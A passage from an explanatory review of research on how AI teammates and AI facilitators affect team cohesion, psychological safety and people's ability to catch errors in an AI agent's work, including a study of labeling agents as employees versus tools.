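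Each human-AI team contained only one human, so the change in tone was in how people addressed a machine. Two people who shared an agent might save their friendliness for each other, or they might start giving each other orders too. Ju and Aral note that their platform could also host teams with several people, so an experiment with two humans and an agent seems feasible.

People also made 62 percent fewer direct edits to the text when their partner was an AI. Those who realized their partner was an AI made slightly more edits than those who mistook it for a person, and Ju and Aral suggest that this might reflect closer oversight. That's possible, but a count of edits doesn't distinguish correcting a false claim from swapping one adjective for another.

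### A robot that admits its mistakes

The early direct evidence that a machine can improve how people talk to each other comes from robots. In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team* (Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues, 2020), 51 groups, each with three people and a small humanoid robot, played 30 rounds of a game about building railroad tracks. A round succeeded only if every player completed a track. The researchers rigged the game so that each player, including the robot, failed twice.

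In some groups, the robot ended each round with a vulnerable remark, such as "Sorry guys, I made the mistake this round." In others, it made a neutral remark about the score, and in the rest it stayed silent. Participants talked for an average of 254 seconds over the game with the vulnerable robot, compared with 124 seconds with the neutral robot and 120 seconds with the silent one. Nearly all of this talk was between the humans. Participants with the vulnerable robot also responded to each other more as the game went on, and this increase was steeper than with the neutral robot.

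This is a beneficial spillover effect. The result is easier to interpret than that of the rescue experiment described earlier, because every group had the same number of people. But every group also had a robot, so the experiment shows that a robot's remarks matter but doesn't show whether a team does better with a robot than without one. The remarks also mixed admissions of error with personal stories and corny jokes, so a robot that only told jokes might have got people talking just as much.

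Participants talked more with the vulnerable robot and described their groups as more fun and more positive, but not as more supportive. They divided talking time more evenly with the vulnerable and neutral robots than with the silent one, but the vulnerable robot had no advantage over the neutral one. Traeger and colleagues also mention an earlier, more limited version of the experiment in which people were more likely to explain their own mistakes when the robot was vulnerable. Explaining mistakes is closer to psychological safety, and to what oversight needs, than the total amount of conversation is.

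Encouragement from a robot can also displace encouragement from people. In *The Influence of Robot Verbal Support on Human Team Members*, researchers formed teams of two insiders, one outsider and a robot that gave the outsider verbal support. The outsiders spoke more, but the insiders gave them fewer of the small signals, such as "right" and "mm-hm", that show someone is listening.

### Facilitators that draw out quiet members

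Researchers usually test AI facilitators with a hidden-profile task, in which a group must choose the best of several options but each member sees only some of the facts. The members can find the right answer only by combining what they know. Groups often fail because they keep discussing the facts everyone already has.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 281 groups of five chose a city to host a sporting event. The full set of facts favored a city called Eldoron, but each member's own facts favored Myloria. Some groups had no help, some saw a message at the start encouraging everyone to share information, some had a human facilitator without special training, and some had GPT-4o as a facilitator. The AI facilitator knew none of the facts about the cities. It posted every 90 seconds, summarizing the discussion and often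 calling on people by name.

Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 percent of the groups with an AI facilitator, compared with 47 percent of the groups with a human facilitator and 39 percent of the groups without help. The groups with an AI facilitator discussed about three more of the 30 facts than the groups without help did, without sending more messages. The most active members contributed as much as before, so the gain seems to have come from members who would otherwise have added nothing.

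Yet the decisions didn't improve. Of the groups with an AI facilitator, 23 percent chose Eldoron, compared with 31 percent of the groups without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the AI groups had just counted the good and bad points they had mentioned, 63 percent would have chosen correctly. Facts about Myloria, the city everyone had liked at first, were more strongly related to the final choice than facts about the alternatives. In the budget team, the program manager might likewise mention the foundation's new priorities without the team changing its income figure.

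Alsobay and colleagues also measured cohesion, though only by asking whether people would rather repeat the task with the same group or a new one. In every condition, 77 to 80 percent chose the same group. The facilitator got silent people to contribute, and by this measure it neither brought members closer nor made the group noticeably less appealing. Some people appreciated being called on, while others felt singled out.

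In a newer trial, an AI facilitator did improve decisions. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three strangers choose the best of three job candidates. GPT-5 followed the discussion and intervened only when it rated an intervention as likely to help. It could summarize, nudge a quiet member, or play devil's advocate when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. In some groups everyone saw these messages, while in others each member received private ones. Groups chose the right candidate 56.5 percent of the time in both versions, compared with 32.6 percent without a facilitator.

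Several differences between the trials could explain why decisions improved only in the second. The second trial had a newer model, better timing and a devil's advocate. Its task may also have been easier, because the members started with different favorite candidates instead of all favoring the same wrong one.

Córdova and colleagues scored a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so two correct votes and one dissent counted as a failure. Groups with a facilitator sent about 60 percent more messages expressing agreement and were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the improvement may have come from persuading a last holdout. This helps when the majority is right, but a facilitator that speeds up agreement could do damage in the budget team, where the only person with a doubt is right. Reporting how often the majority chose correctly would help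 separate better judgment from greater agreement.

Participants' ratings of their group, including mutual respect, did not differ significantly between conditions. One participant wrote that the AI facilitator "seemed to understand me more than my teammates did," which does not suggest strong bonds between the humans.

It is also hard to get team members to participate equally. In the trial by Córdova and colleagues, the inequality in how much members wrote was similar with and without a facilitator. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three dividing money among charities took 15 turns per round on their own and about 10 to 14 with an AI facilitator, but the facilitator had little effect on the balance between members. In *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams* (2026), an agent collected feedback that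 people might hesitate to give a colleague and passed it on. This made speaking times more equal in a laboratory study of 28 people, but a field study with ten people at a consulting firm ran into organizational barriers.

AI facilitators can probably be designed to crowd people out less. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) compared a facilitator that followed expert-written instructions with one that used instructions the system had learned itself. The second facilitator intervened mainly when someone seemed excluded or confused or when the discussion stalled. It took about 25 percent fewer turns, and participants rated their groups as equally productive. The AI's manner also matters. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), psychological safety differed between teams with a supportive AI persona and teams with a contrarian one.

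Oversight may not require equal talking time. The program manager needs to say only one sentence about the foundation, and the facilitator in the trial by Alsobay and colleagues was most effective at getting a silent member to contribute one fact.

### From sharing facts to catching errors

The charity's budget problem is itself a hidden profile, with the relevant information split between the program manager's rumor and the finance officer's grant letter. But sharing a fact from an information sheet carries almost no social risk, since the sheet is correct and nobody else in the group wrote it. The program manager has only a vague doubt, and raising it means questioning a figure that the finance officer has apparently accepted. A nudge that gets people to share facts about a fictional city may not be enough to get the program manager to voice that doubt.

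The facilitators in both hidden-profile trials also hadn't produced any of the work under discussion. The researchers withheld the answer from them and limited them to managing the discussion. In the budget team, the agent that might invite doubts about the income sheet also wrote it. It may find nothing to question, and if its summary lists the income figure as agreed, doubts become harder to raise. Neither trial tested whether groups would notice a summary that left out or misreported something important.

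A better test would use teams whose members already know each other and give an agent to a random half of the teams without removing anyone. Researchers would plant errors in both the agent's work and the human members' work, then record who noticed each error, whom they told and whether anyone fixed it. To test the first mechanism, they could ask a commercial employee to find a flaw in a technical plan with and without the agent's explanations. They would also measure cohesion before and after, to see whether the teams that grew closer also caught more errors.

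It would be important to count colleagues' errors separately from the agent's. An agent that explains everyone's work could make people better at checking their colleagues, but its fluent explanations could also make them less likely to check the agent. A combined total could then show no change.

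## The case that close teams are not always better at catching errors

Many psychologists doubt that a closer team catches more errors. Friends may not want to embarrass each other, and people may see little reason to check the work of a colleague they trust. Both those who fear that AI will drive colleagues apart and those who hope it will bring them together may assume that closeness helps. If it can hurt checking as well as help it, an AI teammate could weaken a team's cohesion without harming its oversight, or strengthen its cohesion and make its oversight worse.

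### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis made the best-known version of this argument in the early 1970s. He studied foreign-policy disasters, including the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation of the Vietnam War, to explain how capable advisers could have approved such poor plans. He blamed "groupthink," in which the wish to agree replaces critical thought. Members of a close group value each other's approval, so those with doubts keep quiet. The others take their silence for consent, and each doubter feels like the only one. Members press anyone who does object to fall in line, and some, whom Janis called "mindguards," keep unwelcome information from the group. As a result, the group soon stops looking for flaws in the plan it favors.

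*Twenty Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) summarizes Janis's theory that groupthink is most likely when a highly cohesive group is also cut off from experts, searches little for information and has a leader who steers the decision. The charity's budget team comes close to this. The director wants the draft by noon, nobody has called the foundation, and the program manager has taken the finance officer's silence for approval.

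Later researchers have had trouble showing that closeness itself harms group decisions. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviews the case studies, the most ambitious of which was by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in 1992. They used books and articles about ten historical decisions to rate how each group had behaved, then tested which of Janis's conditions were associated with a push for agreement. They found an association with faulty structures and procedures, but little or none with cohesion. Historians who know that a plan failed may describe the meetings behind it more harshly, so the ratings are not independent of the outcome, but that bias should have made Janis's theory easier to confirm.

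Even the Watergate cover-up, which Janis considered the clearest case of groupthink, is a doubtful example. Bertram Raven mapped the relationships among Nixon's advisers and found that they were not close to each other, though they shared loyalty to Nixon and a wish to belong. Janis replied that an inner circle of five had been close when it made the crucial decisions. If Raven was right, a powerful boss can silence people who don't like each other, and the budget team's silence may have more to do with a director who takes corrections badly than with friendship.

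Esser also describes a reanalysis by Clark McCauley that separates two ways of going along with a group. McCauley argued that some advisers in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions agreed in public while doubting in private, whereas the members in four other groupthink decisions had come to believe in the plan. When people oversee AI, making it safer to speak would help a program manager who privately doubts the income figure, but not one who has read the agent's fluent explanation and now believes it.

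Laboratory experiments have been inconclusive too. Callaway and Esser (1984), in *Groupthink*, varied groups' cohesiveness and whether they had an adequate decision-making procedure. Highly cohesive groups without an adequate procedure tended to make the worst decisions, as Janis would have predicted, but groups of intermediate cohesiveness made the best ones. These results are weaker evidence than a planned comparison would provide, because Callaway and Esser reached them after redrawing their categories of cohesiveness. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, produced poor decisions by combining cohesion with a threat to members' self-esteem. But they induced cohesion by giving the groups labels, which is very different from the cohesion that develops over years of working together.

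Choi and Kim (1999) noted that closed leadership and time pressure seemed to promote groupthink, while the evidence on cohesion was still inconclusive. Good procedures may protect a close group from groupthink. Esser cites a study of the jury that tried the carmaker John DeLorean. The jury was cohesive and met most of Janis's other conditions for groupthink but showed no symptoms of it, which the researchers attributed mainly to the jury's methodical way of working.

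### Performance and decision quality

Mullen and Copper found a real but small correlation of 0.25 between cohesion and performance. If both follow a bell curve, about 58 percent of teams with above-average cohesion also perform above average, compared with 50 percent if there were no connection. Sports teams raise the average, with a correlation of 0.54. The correlation was 0.23 for military units and 0.20 for other real teams, which have more in common with a budget team.

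Cohesion can improve performance. In 23 tests where researchers induced high or low cohesion and then measured how groups performed, the correlation was 0.22. But the few studies that followed groups over time suggest that performance affects cohesion more than cohesion affects performance. From these studies, Mullen and Copper tentatively estimated the effect of cohesion on later performance at 0.08 and the effect of performance on later cohesion at 0.36.

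Mullen and Copper also tested a common explanation of why cohesion helps, that it smooths coordination. If so, cohesion should matter most when members depend heavily on each other. But its correlation with performance was 0.25 in groups that had to interact a lot and 0.22 in groups that did not, a difference well within the range of chance. This counts against the idea that friendly colleagues will piece together their separate clues more easily. Mullen and Copper think members of cohesive groups simply work harder because they like the task, and they doubt that building friendships or pride would raise performance.

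That last conclusion may be too strong. *Cohesion and performance in groups* (Beal, Cohen and colleagues, 2003) reanalyzed the evidence with newer methods and found that liking, commitment and pride were each related to performance. It also found that cohesion was more closely related to what team members did than to the results they achieved. The larger meta-analysis from 2021 again found a stronger link for task cohesion than for social cohesion. Liking may therefore contribute to performance, but the evidence for commitment is stronger.

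Performance in these studies ranges from winning matches to assembling products, and much of it depends on effort. Oversight depends more on judgment, where the benefit of cohesion seems to disappear. *Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision-Making* (Mullen, Anthony and colleagues, 1994) pooled tests of the groupthink hypothesis and found no significant overall effect of cohesion on the quality of decisions, although more cohesive groups decided worse under some conditions. An average near zero could hide benefits in some teams and harm in others. This result is compatible with the performance findings, because people who care about a project will work hard on it whether or not the plan is sound.

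None of these meta-analyses measured whether teams caught planted errors. A team could produce excellent budgets because its members rarely make mistakes, and still be poor at noticing the agent's mistakes.

### Why better hospital units reported more errors

Edmondson discovered, almost by accident, a problem with counting the errors that teams catch. In the early 1990s, Edmondson joined a study of medication errors in hospitals, expecting units with good leadership and good relationships to have fewer of them. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) reports that, across eight units, investigators instead detected more errors where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly. Adjusting for the severity of patients' illness made the correlation slightly stronger, so sicker patients in the higher-rated units don't seem to explain it.

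Edmondson concluded that a detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. To check this, a researcher who knew neither the survey results nor the error counts spent a couple of days observing each unit and interviewing nurses. The units differed noticeably in how willing people were to discuss mistakes, and the differences fit Edmondson's explanation. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, managers of the more open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes, while managers of the punitive units tended to wear business suits. One nurse in a punitive unit recalled being made to feel "like a two-year-old who had been bad."

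A hypothetical example shows how misleading a count of reported errors can be. Suppose an open unit makes 20 errors a month and reports 80 percent of them, while a fearful unit makes 30 and reports 20 percent. The open unit reports 16 errors and the fearful one reports 6. A hospital director who sees only the reports will praise the fearful unit, although it made 50 percent more errors and left 24 of them unreported.

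The same mistake is easy to make with AI. If a company counts how often its teams correct their agents, a fall in corrections could mean that the agents have improved, that people have stopped reading carefully, or that people notice errors and quietly fix their own copies. Researchers can avoid much of this ambiguity by planting errors, because they then know how many there are.

In the hospital study, the units with better relationships reported more errors. A low error count is therefore not proof that a team works well together, nor is a rising one proof that it is falling apart. The study does not show that closeness is harmful, though with only eight units it cannot rule out that some of the closer ones really made more mistakes.

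### Psychological safety and learning

Edmondson's study of hospital units led her to study psychological safety directly. For *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer. To measure safety, she asked them how far they agreed with statements such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you." She also asked about learning behavior, which includes seeking feedback, asking for help and talking about errors.

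Teams that felt safer reported much more learning behavior, with a correlation of 0.80. The correlation was still 0.60 when managers outside the team rated the learning, so the members' general mood is unlikely to explain all of it. Those managers also gave better performance ratings to teams that reported more learning behavior. Once Edmondson controlled for learning behavior, safety no longer predicted performance, which suggests that safety helps by encouraging that behavior.

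The survey is limited evidence about oversight. Edmondson measured everything at about the same time, so successful teams may have felt safer because they were successful. The outside managers also barely distinguished a team's learning from its performance. Someone who often asks for feedback may still miss errors, such as a wrong date in a grant letter.

Edmondson distinguishes psychological safety from cohesion because of groupthink, in which members of a close group can become unwilling to disagree. In the furniture company she studied, teams felt safer when their leader coached them and when they had adequate information and resources. After Edmondson controlled for these factors, how long members had worked in the team made no significant difference to how safe they felt. This is encouraging for teams whose ties an AI might loosen, since a leader can coach people who seldom socialize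 with each other.

But safety and liking may not be fully separable. When Edmondson interviewed employees to develop the survey, one sign of safety was that teammates took an interest in each other as people. A member of one successful product team thought their mutual respect came from getting to know each other. If that is how safety usually develops, an AI that displaced small talk could weaken it indirectly.

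### Loyal objectors

Defenders of cohesion can reply to the groupthink argument that people have little reason to object unless they care about the group, because objecting takes effort and may annoy others. Dominic Packer's *On Being Both With Us and Against Us* (2008) develops this idea into a psychological theory. It distinguishes dissent, in which people challenge a group's norms in order to change them, from disengagement, in which they distance themselves from the group. Both are failures to conform, but only dissent helps a team correct its errors.

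Packer's theory is about identification, meaning how much membership in a group matters to a person. Identification is closer to commitment and pride than to liking. People who identify strongly usually conform more than others, but the theory predicts the reverse when they think a norm is harming the group. Packer and Chasteen (2010) tested this in *Loyal Deviance* by asking people to reflect on the harm a norm could do. Strongly identified members became willing to dissent when they thought about harm to the group, but not when they thought about harm to individuals. When asked about past disagreements, strongly identified members said they had objected for the group's sake.

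Later studies suggest what triggers such loyalty. *To dissent and protect*, which examined Republicans among others, found that people who identified strongly with their group and held unusual opinions were more willing to voice them only when the prevailing opinion made them fear for the group's future. *The Motivational Dynamics of Dissent Decisions* found that strong identifiers were more willing to dissent than weak ones when researchers had put them in a frame of mind that favors long-term goals. The budget team's noon deadline encourages short-term thinking. If the director asked what would happen in July if the foundation didn't renew the grant, the program manager's commitment might become a reason to speak.

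Members who care about the group still won't dissent if they see nothing wrong. *Loyal rebels* (2017), which applies Packer's theory to organizations, describes the trigger for dissent as a gap between what the group does and some better standard. When an AI agent produces a tidy, plausible income sheet, that gap is hard to see, and a devoted employee who trusts the sheet will defend it.

Personality also affects whether people dissent. Packer (2010), in *The interactive influence of conscientiousness and openness to experience on dissent*, had 33 students join what they believed was an online chat about drinking on campus. The other students' messages were prewritten and all favored alcohol. About a third of the participants disagreed. Students who were both open to new ideas and conscientious were the most likely to disagree, but even they were about as likely to stay silent on the point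 as to object. Packer suggests that openness helps people form a different view and conscientiousness makes them express it. How strongly students identified with their university made no difference here, which fits the theory, because nobody had asked them to think about harm to the university.

These experiments mostly concern opinions about the norms of large groups such as universities and political parties. Telling three anonymous students that drinking is a problem is in some ways easier than telling a friend in finance that a figure looks wrong. Still, the experiments show that commitment can lead people to object as well as obey, so a team whose members become less committed could lose some of its best critics.

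### Norms of agreement and norms of criticism

Whether committed members speak up may depend on what they think a good member does. Loyalty means supporting the plan in a team that expects agreement, but looking for the plan's weaknesses in a team that expects criticism. *The Impact of Individualist and Collectivist Group Norms* describes two experiments in which people judged a group member who either shared or rejected the group's opinion. People preferred the member who agreed when the norm was to put the group first, but this preference weakened among those most committed to the group when the norm favored individuality. This suggests that committed members can tolerate a dissenter if their group values independence.

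Postmes, Spears and Cihangir (2001), in *Quality of decision making and group norms*, tested how such norms affect decisions. In two experiments, they gave groups a norm of either consensus or critical thought, then a version of the hidden-profile task described earlier. Only the critical norm improved the groups' decisions. The consensus groups placed more value on facts that everyone already knew, which appeared to explain the difference. The norms had no effect on decisions people made alone, so the benefit seems to come from how members treat each other's information rather than from sharper individual thinking.

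The program manager's rumor about the foundation is exactly the sort of fact that a consensus-minded team undervalues, because nobody else has heard it.

A norm is harder to establish than a procedure, but procedures alone can fail to improve decisions. In *Quality of group decisions by board members*, Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021) gave 141 experienced board members of Dutch nonprofits a hidden-profile task, in which groups of three had to choose the best of three candidates for a management job. Some groups assigned each member a candidate to argue for, some listed pros and cons, and the rest had no procedure. Only about a fifth of the groups chose correctly. The procedures didn't improve the choices, but they made people more confident that they had weighed the pros and cons properly. A team that adds a "challenge the AI" step to its meetings could likewise become more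 confident while catching few additional errors.

Criticism can also harm a team. *Task versus relationship conflict, team performance, and team member satisfaction* (De Dreu and Weingart, 2003) pooled studies of conflict in teams and found that teams with more disagreement, even about the work itself, tended to perform worse and have less satisfied members. Failing teams have more to argue about, so conflict may be partly a result of poor performance. But conflict probably does some harm too, because a team that disputes every figure has less time for the doubtful ones, and arguments about work can become personal.

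### Two close teams and one faulty recommendation

Imagine two food banks, each run by three people who have worked together for years. The two teams are alike in how much their members like each other and care about the work. Both use the same AI agent, which recommends that each food bank cancel one of its two refrigerated trucks because they have been running half empty. But the agent used only figures from January to June, and both trucks are full in the fall, when farms and supermarkets donate far more fresh food.

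Each person has part of the answer. The driver remembers last October. The bookkeeper notices that the figures cover only six months. The manager knows that the rental company has a waiting list, so getting the truck back would take until winter.

The people at the first food bank are proud of never arguing. The bookkeeper assumes that the driver would object if the truck were needed, and the driver assumes that the bookkeeper has checked the figures. The manager sees two thumbs-up in the channel and cancels the truck. The people at the second food bank are no braver or cleverer, but each is expected to name one way a recommendation could be wrong before the team accepts it. The driver mentions October, the bookkeeper realizes why the missing months matter, and the manager says the decision would be hard to reverse, so they keep the truck.

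To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each person in a three-person team has a 50 percent chance of noticing something wrong, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person notices is then 87.5 percent in both teams. If someone who notices speaks up 20 percent of the time under the norm of agreement and 80 percent under the norm of criticism, the chance that the team hears at least one doubt is about 27 percent under agreement and 78 percent under criticism. The real gap could be larger, because silence under the norm of agreement makes the others more confident, while hearing one doubt under the norm of criticism reminds people of their own.

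The norm of criticism can also make up for some loss of attention. If the people at the second food bank came to rely on the agent and each noticed problems only 30 percent of the time, the team would still hear a doubt 56 percent of the time. They would do as badly as the first team only if each person's chance of noticing fell to 12.5 percent. But the team also has to act on the doubts it hears, and it may learn to ignore them if members raise them out of habit.

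### The parts of cohesion that oversight needs

Oversight most plausibly needs commitment to the work. Checking an agent's figures is tedious, and people who don't care how the budget turns out have little reason to open the grant letter or risk an argument about it. Oversight also needs people to feel safe enough to mention a half-formed doubt, and a norm that treats such doubts as help. Neither of these is cohesion in the usual sense, and a questionnaire about whether teammates like each other could miss both. Pride in the team could help or hurt oversight, since it might lead members to guard against mistakes or to deny them.

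Liking each other is the part of cohesion that oversight can most easily do without, at least for a while. Suppose an AI agent took over the budget team's small talk and favors. If the three employees stayed committed and kept questioning each other's figures, they could grow less fond of each other and still catch the wrong grant date. They might even object more readily, with less friendship to protect. Lower social cohesion scores would then be a reason for concern about the employees' well-being, but not by themselves evidence that oversight had weakened.

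An AI may not loosen ties so selectively. In the rescue experiment described earlier, students with an AI teammate reported less belonging and a weaker sense that everyone had an equal voice. The loss of voice should worry a supervisor more, because people who think their opinion counts for little are less likely to raise doubts. Loss of contact may also matter more in new teams than in established ones. The budget team's current employees already know how the director reacts to bad news, but a new finance officer who takes every small question to the agent might get along with everyone and still not know whether it is safe to tell the director that a figure is wrong.

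## The case that the AI's label and role decide the outcome

Suppose two charities use the same AI agent to draft their budgets, and both drafts make the same mistake of counting a $60,000 grant as income for the whole year. At the first charity, the finance officer runs the agent like any other program, and its drafts go out under the officer's name. The second charity gives the agent a name, a job title and a place on the organizational chart, and the agent posts drafts as its own work. Some researchers expect the second charity to miss the error more often. If they are right, there is no general answer to whether AI teammates help or harm a team, because much depends on how managers set up the agent.

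Managers decide what to call the agent, how much authority to give it and who answers for its mistakes. The name may affect whether people treat a draft as their own work or a colleague's. Authority affects how much time people have to object. If the agent can only propose an income figure, the program manager can object until the director signs, but if it can send the budget to the foundation itself, an objection may come too late. These decisions usually go together, since an agent with a job title tends to get tasks and powers to match. Researchers have tested names and labels far more than authority.

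### What firms mean by an AI employee

*Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI employee as an agent with a formal role in an organization, such as a set of tasks, access to data or some power to act. The underlying technology is often the same as in an agent that one person operates. The paper's example is an imaginary agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job description and gets monthly performance reviews. It matches invoices to purchase orders, writes approval memos and schedules routine payments, but a human manager must approve payments before they go out.

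Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. About 31 percent said their leadership presents AI as a teammate or employee, and 23 percent said their organization lists AI agents on an organizational or workflow chart. The organizations that list agents tended to be larger and were more often in technology or financial services. Most still present AI as a tool. Among their managers, 76 percent said leadership describes it that way, and 51 percent said leadership describes it as a teammate.

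### Identical documents under three labels

A survey cannot isolate the effect of a label, because organizations choose both their AI systems and how to describe them. So in January 2026, Wiles and colleagues ran an experiment with the same managers, 813 of whom returned and passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. Finance managers got budget documents, and human resources managers got job descriptions.

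The researchers told one group that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. They told a second group that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee, and a third that they came from Alex, a human employee. Both had supposedly joined the manager's team as direct reports six months earlier and appeared on the department's organizational chart.

These descriptions differed in more than the label. Managers in the tool group read that they had only recently started using the tool, and people may check a new tool more carefully than an assistant that has been in place for six months, regardless of the label. The tool group also read that they had produced the drafts themselves. The experiment is therefore a better test of the effect of the agent's whole role than of its label alone.

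Wiles and colleagues found that the labels had no statistically significant average effect on any of their main outcomes. Managers in the tool group caught about 41 percent of the errors, and the AI employee label changed that rate by less than half a percentage point. Some managers may not have taken in the label, since only about 76 percent of the tool group could later say correctly who or what had drafted the documents, compared with about 89 percent of the AI employee group.

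The results were different among managers whose organizations already list AI agents on their charts:

| Outcome in organizations that list AI agents | AI tool label | AI employee label |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted errors caught | 37% | about 30% |
| Overall accuracy score | 0.44 | about 0.37 |
| Managers requesting further review when a needless request had a cost | 50% | about 72% |
| Responsibility managers assigned to themselves | 51% | about 42% |
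| Responsibility managers assigned to the AI | 19% | about 27% |

Wiles and colleagues had expected the label to matter most in these organizations. A manager who has never seen an AI agent on an org chart may dismiss "AI employee" as marketing, but one who works with such agents has reason to take it seriously. If this is right, the average effect should grow as more organizations put agents on their charts.

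### Sixteen, seventeen or eighteen percent

Different accounts of the experiment give different figures for the drop in errors caught. The March paper's 16 percent is the fall in the accuracy score, which combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that were correct. A manager who catches four of ten errors and raises one false alarm scores about 0.53. The share of errors caught fell by about 7 percentage points from 37 percent, a drop of roughly 19 percent.

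BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, which summarizes the *Harvard Business Review* version, reports a drop of 18 percent. Heil (2026), in a blog post also titled *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, gives 17 percent from a newer draft of the paper. The analysis or the choice of measure probably changed slightly between versions. The differences hardly matter because the estimate is so uncertain. A rough calculation from the standard errors in the March paper suggests that the true drop in errors caught could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a third.

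More importantly, some accounts don't say whom the figure describes. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, reports that people caught 18 percent fewer errors when the work supposedly came from an AI employee, but doesn't mention that this was true only of managers whose organizations list AI agents. Neither does the BCG summary. Readers could easily conclude that the label makes everyone careless, although most managers in the experiment checked about as well under either label.

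### How far to trust the subgroup

Even when a treatment has no average effect, researchers can often find a subgroup in which it seems to have one. If a label made no difference to anybody and researchers tested its effect in ten independent subgroups, using the usual 5 percent significance threshold, they would have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one significant effect.

In the experiment's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the researchers said they would balance the three groups by field, how often managers review others' work and how often they use AI. The public part doesn't mention organizational charts, but the full analysis plan is private. According to Heil, the split by organizational chart was not the main one the researchers preregistered.

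The subgroup is also small. If 23 percent of the 813 managers worked at organizations that list agents, each label had only about 60 managers. A few unusually careful or careless reviewers could noticeably change the result.

There are better reasons to take the result seriously. The difference in requests for further review was large enough that chance alone would rarely produce it. Managers who requested more reviews also caught fewer errors and took less responsibility, as the theory predicts, although these outcomes are related, so they aren't independent confirmation. Wiles and colleagues also found that daily AI use, company size and working in technology did not produce the same pattern.

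But they did not report this check for seniority. About 43 percent of respondents at organizations that list agents were managers rather than directors or executives, compared with 30 percent elsewhere. Junior managers may be quicker to pass a doubtful document to someone else, especially if they think of its author as a member of staff. The researchers assigned labels at random but could not assign managers to employers, so the experiment can't show that the chart itself makes the label matter.

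### The accountability wedge

Wiles and colleagues explain the result with what they call an accountability wedge, a gap between whom people feel is responsible for an error and whom the organization can actually hold responsible. Their argument goes like this:

1. Managers use the label to judge whose work they are approving. A draft made with a tool seems like their own, while a draft from an employee seems like someone else's.
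2. People examine work more carefully when they expect to answer for it.
3. Managers who think an employee produced the draft assign more of the blame for its errors to that employee, so they have less reason to check it.
4. If the employee is a person, the blame can have consequences. The organization can retrain, discipline or dismiss the person, who therefore has a reason to be careful.
5. An AI agent faces no such consequences. The organization can still hold only people responsible, but those people now feel less responsible.

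In an interview for HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compared this to naming a spreadsheet Steve. People usually blame themselves for their spreadsheet mistakes, but if they called the spreadsheet Steve for long enough, they might start to think Steve had made them. One manager the researchers interviewed already thought this way about errors by the organization's AI, saying "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology."

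The argument also draws on a distinction in economics between formal authority, which is the right to approve a decision, and real authority, which belongs to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. The charity's director has formal authority over the budget, but if the director signs whatever the agent drafts, the agent in effect sets the budget.

The experiment supports the argument only in part. Among managers at organizations that list agents, those who thought a person had drafted the documents took more responsibility than the tool group, by about 6 percentage points, and caught slightly more errors. This fits the idea that people check more carefully when they feel responsible, but not the idea that any employee's draft seems like someone else's work. The subgroup was small, so both differences could be due to chance. At the other organizations, the human label lowered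 managers' own share of responsibility by about 6 points but barely changed how many errors they caught.

Managers may also check a person's work to help that person improve. Across the full experiment, about 84 percent of the tool group said they would give feedback or coaching to improve the drafts. The human label raised this share by 8 percentage points, while the AI employee label raised it by less than 3 points, an increase that could easily be due to chance. Perhaps managers delegated to ALEX-3 as they would to a person but saw little point in teaching it. Managers might therefore check an agent's work more carefully if they could see it learning from corrections, but the experiment did not test this.

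People can also have practical reasons to check less. *Delegation and Verification under AI* presents a mathematical model in which workers weigh the effort of checking against its benefits to them, and some rationally check less than their employer would want. Small differences in how well workers can verify work lead to very different behavior in the model, even without any psychological bias. These incentives can't explain the differences between the labels, because all three groups had the same documents and the same rewards. But they may matter more than the label in a real office. For example, a finance officer with 30 drafts to approve by noon will probably skim them whether they come from a tool or from ALEX-3.

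### Who does the extra checking

Nearly every manager asked for further review when it was free, so Wiles and colleagues attached a reward and a penalty to asking. Managers gained three tickets if they asked for review after catching fewer than half the errors, and lost three if they asked after catching more than half. The 44 percent rise in requests, from 50 to about 72 percent of managers, was measured in this version.

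Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, described such requests as passing the buck and making more work for colleagues (Rogelberg, 2026, *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*). But most managers had missed more than half the errors, so asking for help was often the right decision. At organizations that list agents, managers' decisions about whether to ask matched their actual performance about two-thirds of the time under the AI employee label, compared with about half the time under the tool label. Some of this improvement was automatic, because managers who catch fewer errors and ask more often will more often be right to ask.

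More second reviews could make up for weaker first ones. Suppose a second reviewer catches 37 percent of the errors the first one missed. With the tool label, the first reviewer catches 37 percent of errors and half the drafts get a second review, so the two reviewers together catch about 49 percent. With the AI employee label, the first reviewer catches 30 percent, but 72 percent of drafts get a second review, so the total is still about 49 percent. The label would then shift work from the first reviewer to the second without changing the number of errors they miss.

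The total falls to about 45 percent if the second reviewer also sees the agent as an employee and catches only 30 percent. It could fall further if the second reviewer assumes the first has already done the hard part. Wiles and colleagues did not observe any second reviews, so they can't tell which outcome is more realistic.

The requests for a second look could also affect cohesion. They are among the small exchanges that AI is supposed to displace, but here the AI employee label produced more of them. Taking turns checking each other's drafts might bring the program manager and the finance officer closer, though it would probably cause resentment if one of them always passed the checking to the other.

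### When people see the AI as a teammate

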